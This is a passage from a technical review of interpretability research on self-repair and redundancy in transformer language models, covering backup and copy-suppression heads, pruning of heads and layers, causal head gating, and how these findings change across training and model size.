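Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1. As a stronger test, they then ran the models at $\frac{1}{2}$ and $-\frac{1}{2}$, which were not used in the fit. The typical error was 9% of the unit's total range. Across the four models, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. Joining the neighboring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's error by the study's measure, and a quadratic curve did better still, so the response is slightly curved. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the core's values go past those on either statement, the response flattens out and the line no longer fits. These results support a smooth response over the natural range, which a straight line approximates well.

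The models' weights also suggest that the connection exists before any ablation. Units whose input weights more closely matched the direction in which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicted how much a unit contributed in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation. It also doesn't rule out a backup, which would need suitable input weights too.

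### Why the normalization figures differ

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the change in a unit's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%, but it describes a different experiment. The 4.5% limit comes from three example neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and from an intervention that replaces the core's value instead of deleting it. This replacement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, and at high doses it can enlarge it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit doesn't apply to deletion.

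The result rules out normalization as the main cause of the measured effect. All three neurons' contributions to the correct answer went from negative to positive as the dose changed, and dividing by a different positive scale can't change a contribution's sign.

### The name movers again

The true-or-false experiments cover one task and one position in the text, the one where the model gives its answer. Ahmad and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They treated two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core, and used 300 pairs of prompts with the names swapped. Ten of the heads they studied were in later layers, where the change could reach them.

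Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. L11H10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, apparently because it receives the name movers' signal partly through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the core, L11H10's response became nearly straight.

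They conclude that the backup behavior reported in this circuit is the release of opposition that already existed. The evidence is strong for L10H7, where it agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found by other means, but much weaker for the backup name movers. The dose could reach six of the eight documented backups. Two of them, L10H1 and L10H6, had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response, and a third, L10H10, had the shallowest slope of the seven heads that passed. These three are the only ones of the six that Wang and colleagues had found to behave much like name movers, so the heads most likely to be real substitutes barely responded to the dose.

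Yet Gong and colleagues found that zeroing all three name movers raised L10H6's direct contribution to the correct name's lead from 0.07 to 0.21, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero.

The two interventions may disagree because they remove different things. Exchanging the names changes which name the core copies, but at every dose the core's output keeps whatever the two prompts have in common. This could include a signal that a name has been copied, regardless of which one. Zeroing removes that signal too. If the signal suppresses L10H6, the head would respond to zeroing but hardly to changes in the dose. McDougall and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since most backup heads responded about as before when the change in the prediction of "Mary" itself didn't reach them.

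Neither study tested this explanation. Gong and colleagues measured only L10H6's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its total effect. The dose result also depends on the choice of reference values. With the values that Ahmad and colleagues used in their true-or-false experiments, all ten heads passed the test for a nonzero slope.

### Can a dormant backup follow the line?

A head that responds continuously can still be a dormant backup. Suppose a head has $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$. In the intact model it contributes $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so removing it has no effect. At dose zero it contributes 0.5. It therefore fits both Gong and colleagues' description of a dormant backup and Ahmad and colleagues' description of a counterweight.

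The Mistral neuron in the table above comes close to this, contributing about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 without the core's signal. Even the artificial backup in Gong and colleagues' proof fits the law. Its contribution is proportional to $1-q$, where $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are missing. If $q$ could take values in between, the contribution would be linear in $q$, with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$.

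What would distinguish a backup that switches on is a threshold. The table compares the head above with one that does nothing until most of the signal has gone:

| Dose | Straight-line response | Response with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary ablation measures only the first and last rows, where the two heads are identical. In most of the units tested, the measurements at half doses are evidence against a sharp threshold shared by all prompts. But these measurements are averages over hundreds of prompts. If a unit switched on at a dose of 0.8 on some prompts, 0.5 on others and 0.2 on the rest, its average response would look gradual. Ruling this out would require testing finely spaced doses on individual prompts.

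Both kinds of response can also occur in one model. Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-copying heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they removed more heads, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression faded, and it was almost gone after the tenth removal. They then left the name-copying heads in place and deleted those heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The copy suppression heads' direct contributions to the correct name still rose, but the backup heads' contributions did not, and some fell slightly.

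The suppression heads therefore seem to read the output of the name-copying heads directly, while the backup heads respond to changes that reach them through other components. This fits poorly with the simplest version of iterative inference, in which a head that finishes a task leaves a signal that later heads read directly. As a result, a method based on direct connections could find the suppression heads and miss the backups.

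Whether a head is redundant depends on both the slope and $\text{own}$. If $\text{own}$ is negative, as in the first Qwen neuron, losing the core's signal only reduces the unit's opposition. If it is positive, the unit has another source of information about the answer and can replace some of the core's lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues found both kinds of unit, so some are backups in the ordinary sense and others are not, even if one equation describes them all.

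### Does repair help with damaged text?

Self-repair might be useful if the same process helped models cope with typing errors or missing words, which occur in real text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from such damage. They regard this recovery as related to self-repair after ablation but distinct from it.

In one experiment, small transformers without MLP layers were trained on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested on new sequences with between 10% and 90% of the numbers corrupted. The ten-layer model still got half of its answers right with 40% of the numbers corrupted, so recovery doesn't require training on damaged input. Recovery in this model also can't depend on neurons that erase signals, because a model without MLP layers has no neurons.

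Garg and Beck traced the recovery by replacing activations in the corrupted run with those from a clean run. In the first layer, a replacement at a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost the whole effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. They found the same general pattern in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters answering questions in English.

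Removing half or all of the heads in one layer left the ten-layer model's accuracy on corrupted sequences close to normal when averaged across layers. The recovery doesn't seem to depend on any single layer's heads, though the average could hide one layer that matters a lot.

Backup heads aren't needed to explain these findings. A number sequence repeats its rule many times, so a model can infer the next number from the intact parts without other heads taking over from one that reads a damaged number. Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted raised the level of corruption the model could tolerate from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. Training on clean text had therefore left the model much less robust than it could have been, as one might expect if recovery was a by-product of learning the sequences.

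*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looked for heads that handle misspellings. In one model, accuracy on misspelled input was 0.75 after removing the heads the paper linked to typos, compared with 0.80 after removing random heads. But accuracy on correctly spelled input was lower by about the same amount (0.81 compared with 0.87), so the heads weren't needed specifically for typos. In two other models, removing random heads lowered accuracy more than removing the selected ones, on both kinds of input.

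None of these experiments tested whether the components that respond to a missing head also respond to damaged text. An experimenter could test this by freezing the backup heads at their usual outputs while the model reads a misspelled prompt. If self-repair helps on real text, freezing them should hurt predictions more than freezing the same number of other heads.

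## If many heads or whole layers can be pruned, were they doing anything?

Pruning permanently removes heads or layers from a trained model, usually to make it smaller or faster. Since 2019, researchers have pruned large parts of transformers with little loss in average performance. A pruned head may still have mattered on particular texts, or may matter when other heads are missing too, so a small drop in average performance doesn't show that the head did nothing.

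### Removing most heads, with and without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in two trained models without retraining them. One translated English into French. The other was BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing one head at a time changed this score significantly for only eight heads, and four of those eight removals improved it.

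The BLEU score fell to around 30 when Michel and colleagues removed all but a fifth of the encoder's self-attention heads together. If each head's effect were independent of the others, removing many of them should have raised the score, because the changes from removing each of the 96 heads separately add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU. They could remove about 20% of the heads across the whole translation model, and about 40% in BERT, before performance dropped sharply.

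To decide the order of removal, they multiplied each head's output by a variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the intact model, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ was to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value prevents a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others from appearing to have no effect. Removing the heads with the lowest scores first gave better results than ordering them by the effect of removing each one alone.

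Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads, but retrained the model as they did so. They gave each head a gate that could close completely, and added a penalty for open gates to the training objective. In an English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15.

The heads with recognizable roles, such as attending to the adjacent word or linking a verb to its subject, were pruned last. With 17 encoder heads left, every role the researchers had identified was still present. This is good evidence that those roles matter for translation.

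The pruning result is weaker evidence that the other heads had been doing nothing. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't take over the pruned heads' functions. But the remaining encoder heads could still change, and some that had attended to neighboring words began to track grammatical relations too.

In another experiment, Voita and colleagues removed 60% of the heads across all three kinds of attention in the translation model, with a loss of 0.24 BLEU. Michel and colleagues removed only about 20%, without retraining their models. Retraining probably explains part of this gap, although the models, languages and methods of choosing heads also differed.

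Heads that can be pruned from a trained model may have been useful earlier in training. When Voita and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only the 26 heads left after their heaviest pruning, it scored 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model. Michel and colleagues found that during the first two passes through the training data, the damage from pruning grew in proportion to the number of heads removed. A large group of dispensable heads emerged only later.

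### Deleting and swapping whole layers

The 2019 studies didn't cover models that only predict the next token. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each test skipped one layer or swapped two neighboring layers, then ran the model on a million tokens from the Pile without retraining.

The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy when researchers deleted a layer or swapped two, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, since later layers depend on it for their basic input. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so much of what a middle layer contributes doesn't depend on its exact position.

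At the low end of that range, a model keeps only 72% of its accuracy, which is a large drop. The effect looks smaller when measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any single layer except the first raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

Lad and colleagues suspect that transformers work partly like an ensemble, in which many short paths through the network contribute to the prediction and no single path is essential. If so, a layer could contribute to the prediction and still be dispensable. GPT-2 tolerated the changes better than Pythia did, perhaps because of dropout or because each of its layers has fewer parameters. The experiments couldn't separate these explanations.

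Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at how the remaining layers respond when one is missing. They skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how far each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed:

$$\text{change}_l = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}$$

Here $c_l$ is what layer $l$ adds in the intact run, and $\bar c_l$ is what it adds after the removal. They took the largest change over all tokens in ten math problems so that a layer that rarely responded would still show up.

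Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers contributed, while skipping one in the second half changed this much less and had almost no effect on later positions in the text. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction, with each layer working fairly independently.

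*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B and 13B, where deeper layers changed the residual stream less, except for the last layer. A small change can still determine which token the model predicts when the top two have nearly equal scores.

The independence of late layers suggests that a model can keep working after losing one, even with little self-repair, because each layer adds only a small part of the answer. But the measure compares whole layers, so it could miss repair by a few heads. A 5% change in a layer's total output could still restore much of one token's logit.

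### What an average score can hide

Math is the clearest exception to the claim that late layers are dispensable. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped the attention heads in the top layers of language models and kept the MLPs. The models were sometimes surprisingly robust on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news articles, but they always fell to chance on math exercises. Csordás and colleagues cite a similar result from Gromov and colleagues, who could remove half of a model's layers without significantly affecting its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but not without significantly affecting its math performance.

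A pruned model can improve on average while losing a specific ability. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) kept GPT-2 XL's weights fixed and trained an on/off gate for each of its 1,200 heads. The training objective was to close as many gates as possible without raising the loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 729 gates closed.

After the pruning, perplexity on a separate part of WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 9.9% to 10.9%. By this measure, 61% of the heads were useless or harmful. But the pruning also removed most of the model's ability to recall its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, the intact model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages. The pruned model did so for only 473, a drop of 91.5%.

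Measuring exact recitation exaggerates the damage, because one wrong token in 32 counts as a failure. If errors were equally likely at every token, about 93% accuracy per token would be enough to produce the whole drop. By another measure, the damage was still concentrated on memorized text, where the top token's lead over the runner-up fell from 7.68 to 3.86 logits. On other text, it fell only from 2.02 to 1.76.

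The improvement on WikiText may partly come from fitting the gates to Wikipedia articles, since choosing which heads to keep is a mild form of training even when the weights stay fixed. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro fitted the gates to another benchmark, LAMBADA, they got a different set of heads and could remove only 558. They measured each pruned model's language performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so heads that look useless on WikiText may be useful elsewhere. The choice of heads did matter, since zeroing 729 random heads raised WikiText perplexity to 146.82.

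Which heads matter doesn't depend entirely on the text. When Michel and colleagues repeated their removals on a second dataset for each task, the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 with the effects on the first. But both datasets tested the same task, so this is little evidence of how a head that seems useless for translation would affect other tasks.

### Heads that are inactive on some texts

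A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to its role. Many heads put the surplus attention on the first token. If the vector they read there is close to zero, their output is too. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such heads are concentrated in higher layers, and argues that this explains why pruning those layers does less damage.

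A head that can be pruned may be inactive only on certain texts. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B, L16H25, that is dormant on Wikipedia but active on GitHub code. Zeroing it clearly raises the loss on code. Someone who pruned this model based on its Wikipedia loss would probably remove the head, and the damage would appear only on code.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, therefore chose which heads to remove for each input separately. They compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The most reliable method divides the average size of a head's output by the average for all heads in its layer. A threshold of 0.1, for instance, selects heads whose output is less than a tenth of their layer's average.

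On average, about 12% of the heads could be zeroed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The share ranged from about 6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 21% in a version of OLMo-2 7B. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token found fewer than 5% on average, so attention to that token accounts for only part of the inactivity.

The 12% is the share of heads that are dispensable on a typical exam question. Which heads are dispensable changes with the question, so the figure doesn't mean that 12% of the heads are never used.

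Some small models seem to contain idle heads. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes three transformers trained on the same retrieval problem, each with 12 layers and one head per layer. Their attention patterns suggest that each used four of its 12 heads, although three would have been enough. The three models learned very different circuits, apart from the first useful head.

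*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such surplus heads. In a simplified model with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect, one can prune about $H - F$ heads without much loss. With eight heads and three features, for example, about five heads are surplus. A surplus head can do harm, because ordinary attention forces it to attend to irrelevant tokens and add noise. This may be one reason pruning sometimes improves a model.

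### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test all of a model's heads together instead of one at a time. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts all the gates to improve next-token prediction on the correct answers to a task.

A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or its gate may simply have had no reason to move. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice from the same starting point, with a small pressure in opposite directions:

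$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} s(G_{l,h})$$

The function $s$ rises with the gate's value, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed. The two fits give the gate values $G^+$ and $G^-$. If a head matters to the task, the prediction term outweighs the pressure and the gate ends up in the same place both times:

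| Role | $G^+$ (pushed open) | $G^-$ (pushed closed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.1$ gets an irrelevance score of about 0.86 and a facilitation score of only 0.1.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, running it ten times for each model and task with different random seeds. They counted a head as having a role if its score was at least 0.5. The last two columns give the range across the four models:

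| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Math | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

The share of heads in each role was very similar across models, but which heads filled each role varied greatly between runs. On syntax, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating on average, but almost none were facilitating every time. The models used more heads for math, and more consistently, which fits the damage pruning does to math performance.

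Requiring a head to pass in all ten runs is strict, since a head with a 90% chance of passing each run would pass all ten only 35% of the time. Even so, the gap between roughly 1% and 70% on syntax is too large to come from a little noise in a fixed set of facilitating heads. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a run settles on one of them. Some of the variation could also come from heads whose effects are too small for the fitting to classify reliably.

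As a check, they switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct answer, removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it. They had already set the model's other gates to $G^+$, so the result confirms each head's role alongside that particular set of heads. The role could differ in the intact model.

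*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which applies the method to overconfident errors, treats a facilitating score as a sign that a head is necessary. But scores vary between runs, and if a head is facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next, the model needs it only when the heads that could replace it are switched off.

Nam and colleagues also trained gates to preserve Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's ability to learn word tasks from examples while destroying its ability to follow written instructions for them. On forming plurals, a task they had left out of the training, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The heads that the gates suppressed would have seemed nearly useless in an evaluation that used only examples.

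### The same answer by another route

A model that still answers correctly after pruning may be computing the answer in a different way. An informal post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, gives an example from Llama 3 8B. The prompt contained pairs of numbers, such as 28 and 59 or 13 and 29, in which the second number is three more than twice the first. To find where the model inferred the rule, the author copied the residual stream into a run without the examples, one layer at a time. Layer 12 was the earliest layer at which this transferred a rough version of the rule.

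The author then removed all the heads in layers 10 and 11. The answer hardly changed, but the rule now transferred only from layer 14 onward, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. When the author also removed layer 13's heads, the rule transferred only from layer 16 onward, and heads in layer 15 responded strongly. After the author removed those too, the model still gave the correct answer, but the rule no longer transferred from any layer. Instead, nearly the exact answer from the original run transferred.

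The post covers one task and gives no accuracy figures, so it can't show how common such detours are. In this case, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads could already do the work without retraining. If the author had checked only the final answer, the heads in layers 10 and 11 would have seemed to play no part in working out the rule.

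## Do roles and redundancy carry over from small models to large ones?

Most of the roles described so far come from studies of GPT-2 small or models of similar size. The evidence suggests that these roles often recur in larger models, although the heads that perform them can change. In a comparison of six Pythia models, removing name-copying heads did more damage in the larger ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were simply more redundant.

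### Familiar roles in larger models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the Mary and John circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. They found heads with all the roles that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small.

Merullo and colleagues then tried a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three objects with their colors, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. They ranked the heads by path patching and kept the top 2% at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 were in both. Many of the late heads that copy a name in one task copy a color in the other, so "name mover" describes them too narrowly. They seem to copy whichever of several listed options the earlier heads point to.

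The circuits differ in how the earlier heads steer the copying heads. In the name task, S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In the color task, content gatherer heads collect information about the object in the question, which steers the copying heads toward its color. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the color questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colors. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

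The name "content gatherer" comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how Chinchilla 70B, a much larger model with 80 layers of 64 heads, answers multiple-choice questions. Some heads attend to the letter next to the correct answer and raise that letter's logit. Content gatherers in earlier layers supply the information about which answer is correct. GPT-2 medium has a similar arrangement, although for a different task.

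Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 into a run on a different question, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. The components are therefore largely sufficient for choosing the letter, but this experiment doesn't show that they are necessary. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong.

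This study shows that the methods work on a 70-billion-parameter model, but not that the roles found in small models recur there. Smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the correct letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The heads' role was also narrower than it first looked. When the answers were labelled with numbers instead of letters, the model did badly and the heads no longer seemed to contribute.

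Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared models more directly in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tested whether Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, perform the Mary and John task in the same steps. At each step, they measured how much of the effect came from heads with the expected role. Name mover and copy suppression heads supplied more than 70% of the attention heads' direct effect on the logit difference. At the two earlier steps, the heads with the expected roles generally supplied more than half.

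The steps were therefore broadly the same at every size, but not identical. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger models. By these scores, heads with no recognized role also account for a sizable part of some steps.

The number of heads per role changed most with size. Across the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied, the correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues later identified 98 name-copying heads in Pythia-410M and 389 in Pythia-12B, about a quarter of all heads in each case. Their cutoff was lenient, so many of these heads probably contribute very little.

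Induction heads also occur in models with many billions of parameters, but larger models depend on them less for learning a task from examples.

### The same role can help or hurt

The same role may affect the answer differently in a larger model. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Merullo and colleagues found one active negative head in GPT-2 medium, L19H1, which instead attends to the repeated name, the wrong answer, and lowers its logit. This head contributed more to the logit difference than any other. Removing it should therefore hurt the model's performance, whereas the result from GPT-2 small would suggest an improvement.

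Studies of Pythia disagree about copy suppression heads in the same way. Tigges and colleagues report that these heads help by lowering the wrong name's logit. But Gupta and colleagues found that the heads reduce the correct name's lead in the intact model, by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M.

The two groups may have studied different heads. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference, which excludes any copy suppression head that hurts the correct answer. They also required copy suppression to explain at least 10% of a head's effect, a weak requirement because McDougall and colleagues had found that many ordinary late heads in GPT-2 small score above 50% on the same test. For their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues took the two heads in each model whose weights best fit copy suppression, whether those heads helped or hurt the correct answer.

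### Heads that trade places during training

Tigges and colleagues also tracked individual heads using copies of the models saved during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head, L5H9, which continued series such as days of the week, lost this role near the end of training, just as L11H0 took it up more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout, and so did the measured importance of each step in the Mary and John circuit.

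They suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady while heads change roles. This is plausible but untested. Training changes the weights over thousands of steps, while self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed. An experimenter could look for a connection by removing L4H6 shortly before it loses its role and checking whether the heads that later replace it already compensate.

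### Does retraining produce the same heads?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 model configurations repeatedly from different random starting weights. The configurations had between 2 and 12 layers, and the largest was a version of GPT-2 small. The team trained 50 copies of each smaller configuration and five of each 12-layer one.

To compare heads across copies, they ran 100 prompts through each model and recorded every head's attention weights. Let $A_h^m(p)$ be the weights of head $h$ in copy $m$ on prompt $p$, written as one long vector. The stability of head $h$ is its similarity to the best-matching head $h'$ in the same layer of another copy, averaged over the other $N-1$ copies:

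$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[\cos\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_{h'}^n(p)\big)\right]$$

A score of 1 means that every other copy has a head with the same attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the most stable layer and about 0.70 in the least stable layer, which was in the middle of the model. This dip was larger in models with more layers. Longer prompts also lowered the scores, especially in the middle layers.

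Part of the dip may come from how the score works. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer more than heads in middle layers do. An early or late head can therefore score well by matching any of several near-duplicates in another copy, even if none corresponds to it in particular. The score also doesn't measure what heads write, and two heads that attend to the same tokens can have quite different effects.

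Training with AdamW instead of the plain Adam used in this study made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Both are optimizers, rules that update the weights during training, but AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW is a common choice for large models, so the results for plain Adam may exaggerate how much heads in those models would vary.

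Bali and colleagues then tested whether the unstable heads matter. In one copy of each model, they zeroed each head in turn and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to become more negative in deeper layers, which suggests that unstable heads there matter more than stable heads in the same layer. But they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each one covers only 8 to 16 heads. The correlations therefore only weakly support their conclusion that the heads most important to a model may be the hardest to find again in another copy. Since they removed one head at a time, a head whose role other heads could take over would also have looked unimportant.

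The residual stream was much more similar across copies than the heads were, so different sets of heads can apparently add up to a similar residual stream. A finding that L9H9 is necessary therefore applies to one trained model. A finding about name movers as a group is more likely to apply to other copies, though Bali and colleagues didn't test any named roles.

### An account of what happens after a removal

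Gupta and colleagues measured how repair changes with size on the Mary and John task. They zeroed name-copying heads and divided up the response of the rest of the model with an equation:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

All five terms refer to the correct name's lead over the repeated name, in logits:

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make.
- $R$, the release, is how much less the copy suppression heads subtract from the lead.
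- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.
- $H$, the harm, is how far the lead actually falls.

The equation always balances because $N$ is defined as whatever the other terms leave over, so it can't confirm or refute any theory of repair. It is useful for showing how large each response is.

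In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most led to 0.97 logits of repair: 0.32 from release, 0.51 from the backup response, and 0.14 from normalization. The copy suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, about 9% of the lead. Release can't exceed that amount unless those heads start adding to the lead, and removing ten heads already produced most of it. When 20 or more heads were removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

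### Larger Pythia models restore less

Removing the same number of heads from models of different sizes doesn't damage them equally, so it isn't a fair way to compare them. The ten strongest name-copying heads contributed about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and about 3.7 in another. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the six models at the point where the heads removed from each had contributed 0.5 logits.

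After the removal, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B had a net loss of about 0.38 logits. The correct answer's average lead had been about 4.3 logits in both models, so Pythia-12B's prediction became measurably worse, but the correct answer still led by close to 4 logits on average.

A second test used 2,000 new prompts and deficits of roughly 0.8 logits. Gupta and colleagues chose the heads and the strength of the damage beforehand, on other prompts. The last column of the table follows from their figures:

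| Model | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Normalization | Harm | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
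| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models restored everything, and the three larger ones restored less than half. This looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. The models also differ in their numbers of layers and heads. Gupta and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each size, and their error bars reflect only variation between prompts, so the position of the step could be partly due to chance.

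The source of the repair also changed between models. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair came from suppression weakening, while in the next two models almost all of it came from other heads. Comparing only the smallest and largest models would not show this change.

### Why smaller models might have more suppression to release

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for the release but not for the backup response. They call the amount that copy suppression heads subtract in the intact model "standing suppression", and a model with little of it has little to release after damage. Standing suppression was about 1.1 logits (25% of the lead) in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12B.

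To find out why the amounts differ, they used the logit lens to track the correct name's average lead from layer to layer. In the four smaller models, the lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, which they call overshoot. In the two largest models, the lead was highest at the output. They suggest that small models at first form the answer too strongly, which suppression then corrects, while large models form it more precisely from the start.

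They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. In models saved during training, standing suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of the overshoot, but nobody changed either one to see whether the other would change too. The overshoot also depends on which tokens the lens compares. When Gupta and colleagues measured the correct name against the average of all other tokens, instead of against the repeated name, the average lead peaked at the last layer in all six models.

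The results for Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are another difficulty for the hypothesis. Both models overshot, but neither released any meaningful amount of suppression in the second test, and both still restored the whole deficit. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains little of the difference between these two models and the larger ones, because that difference comes mainly from the backup response.

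### Backups that a small total can hide

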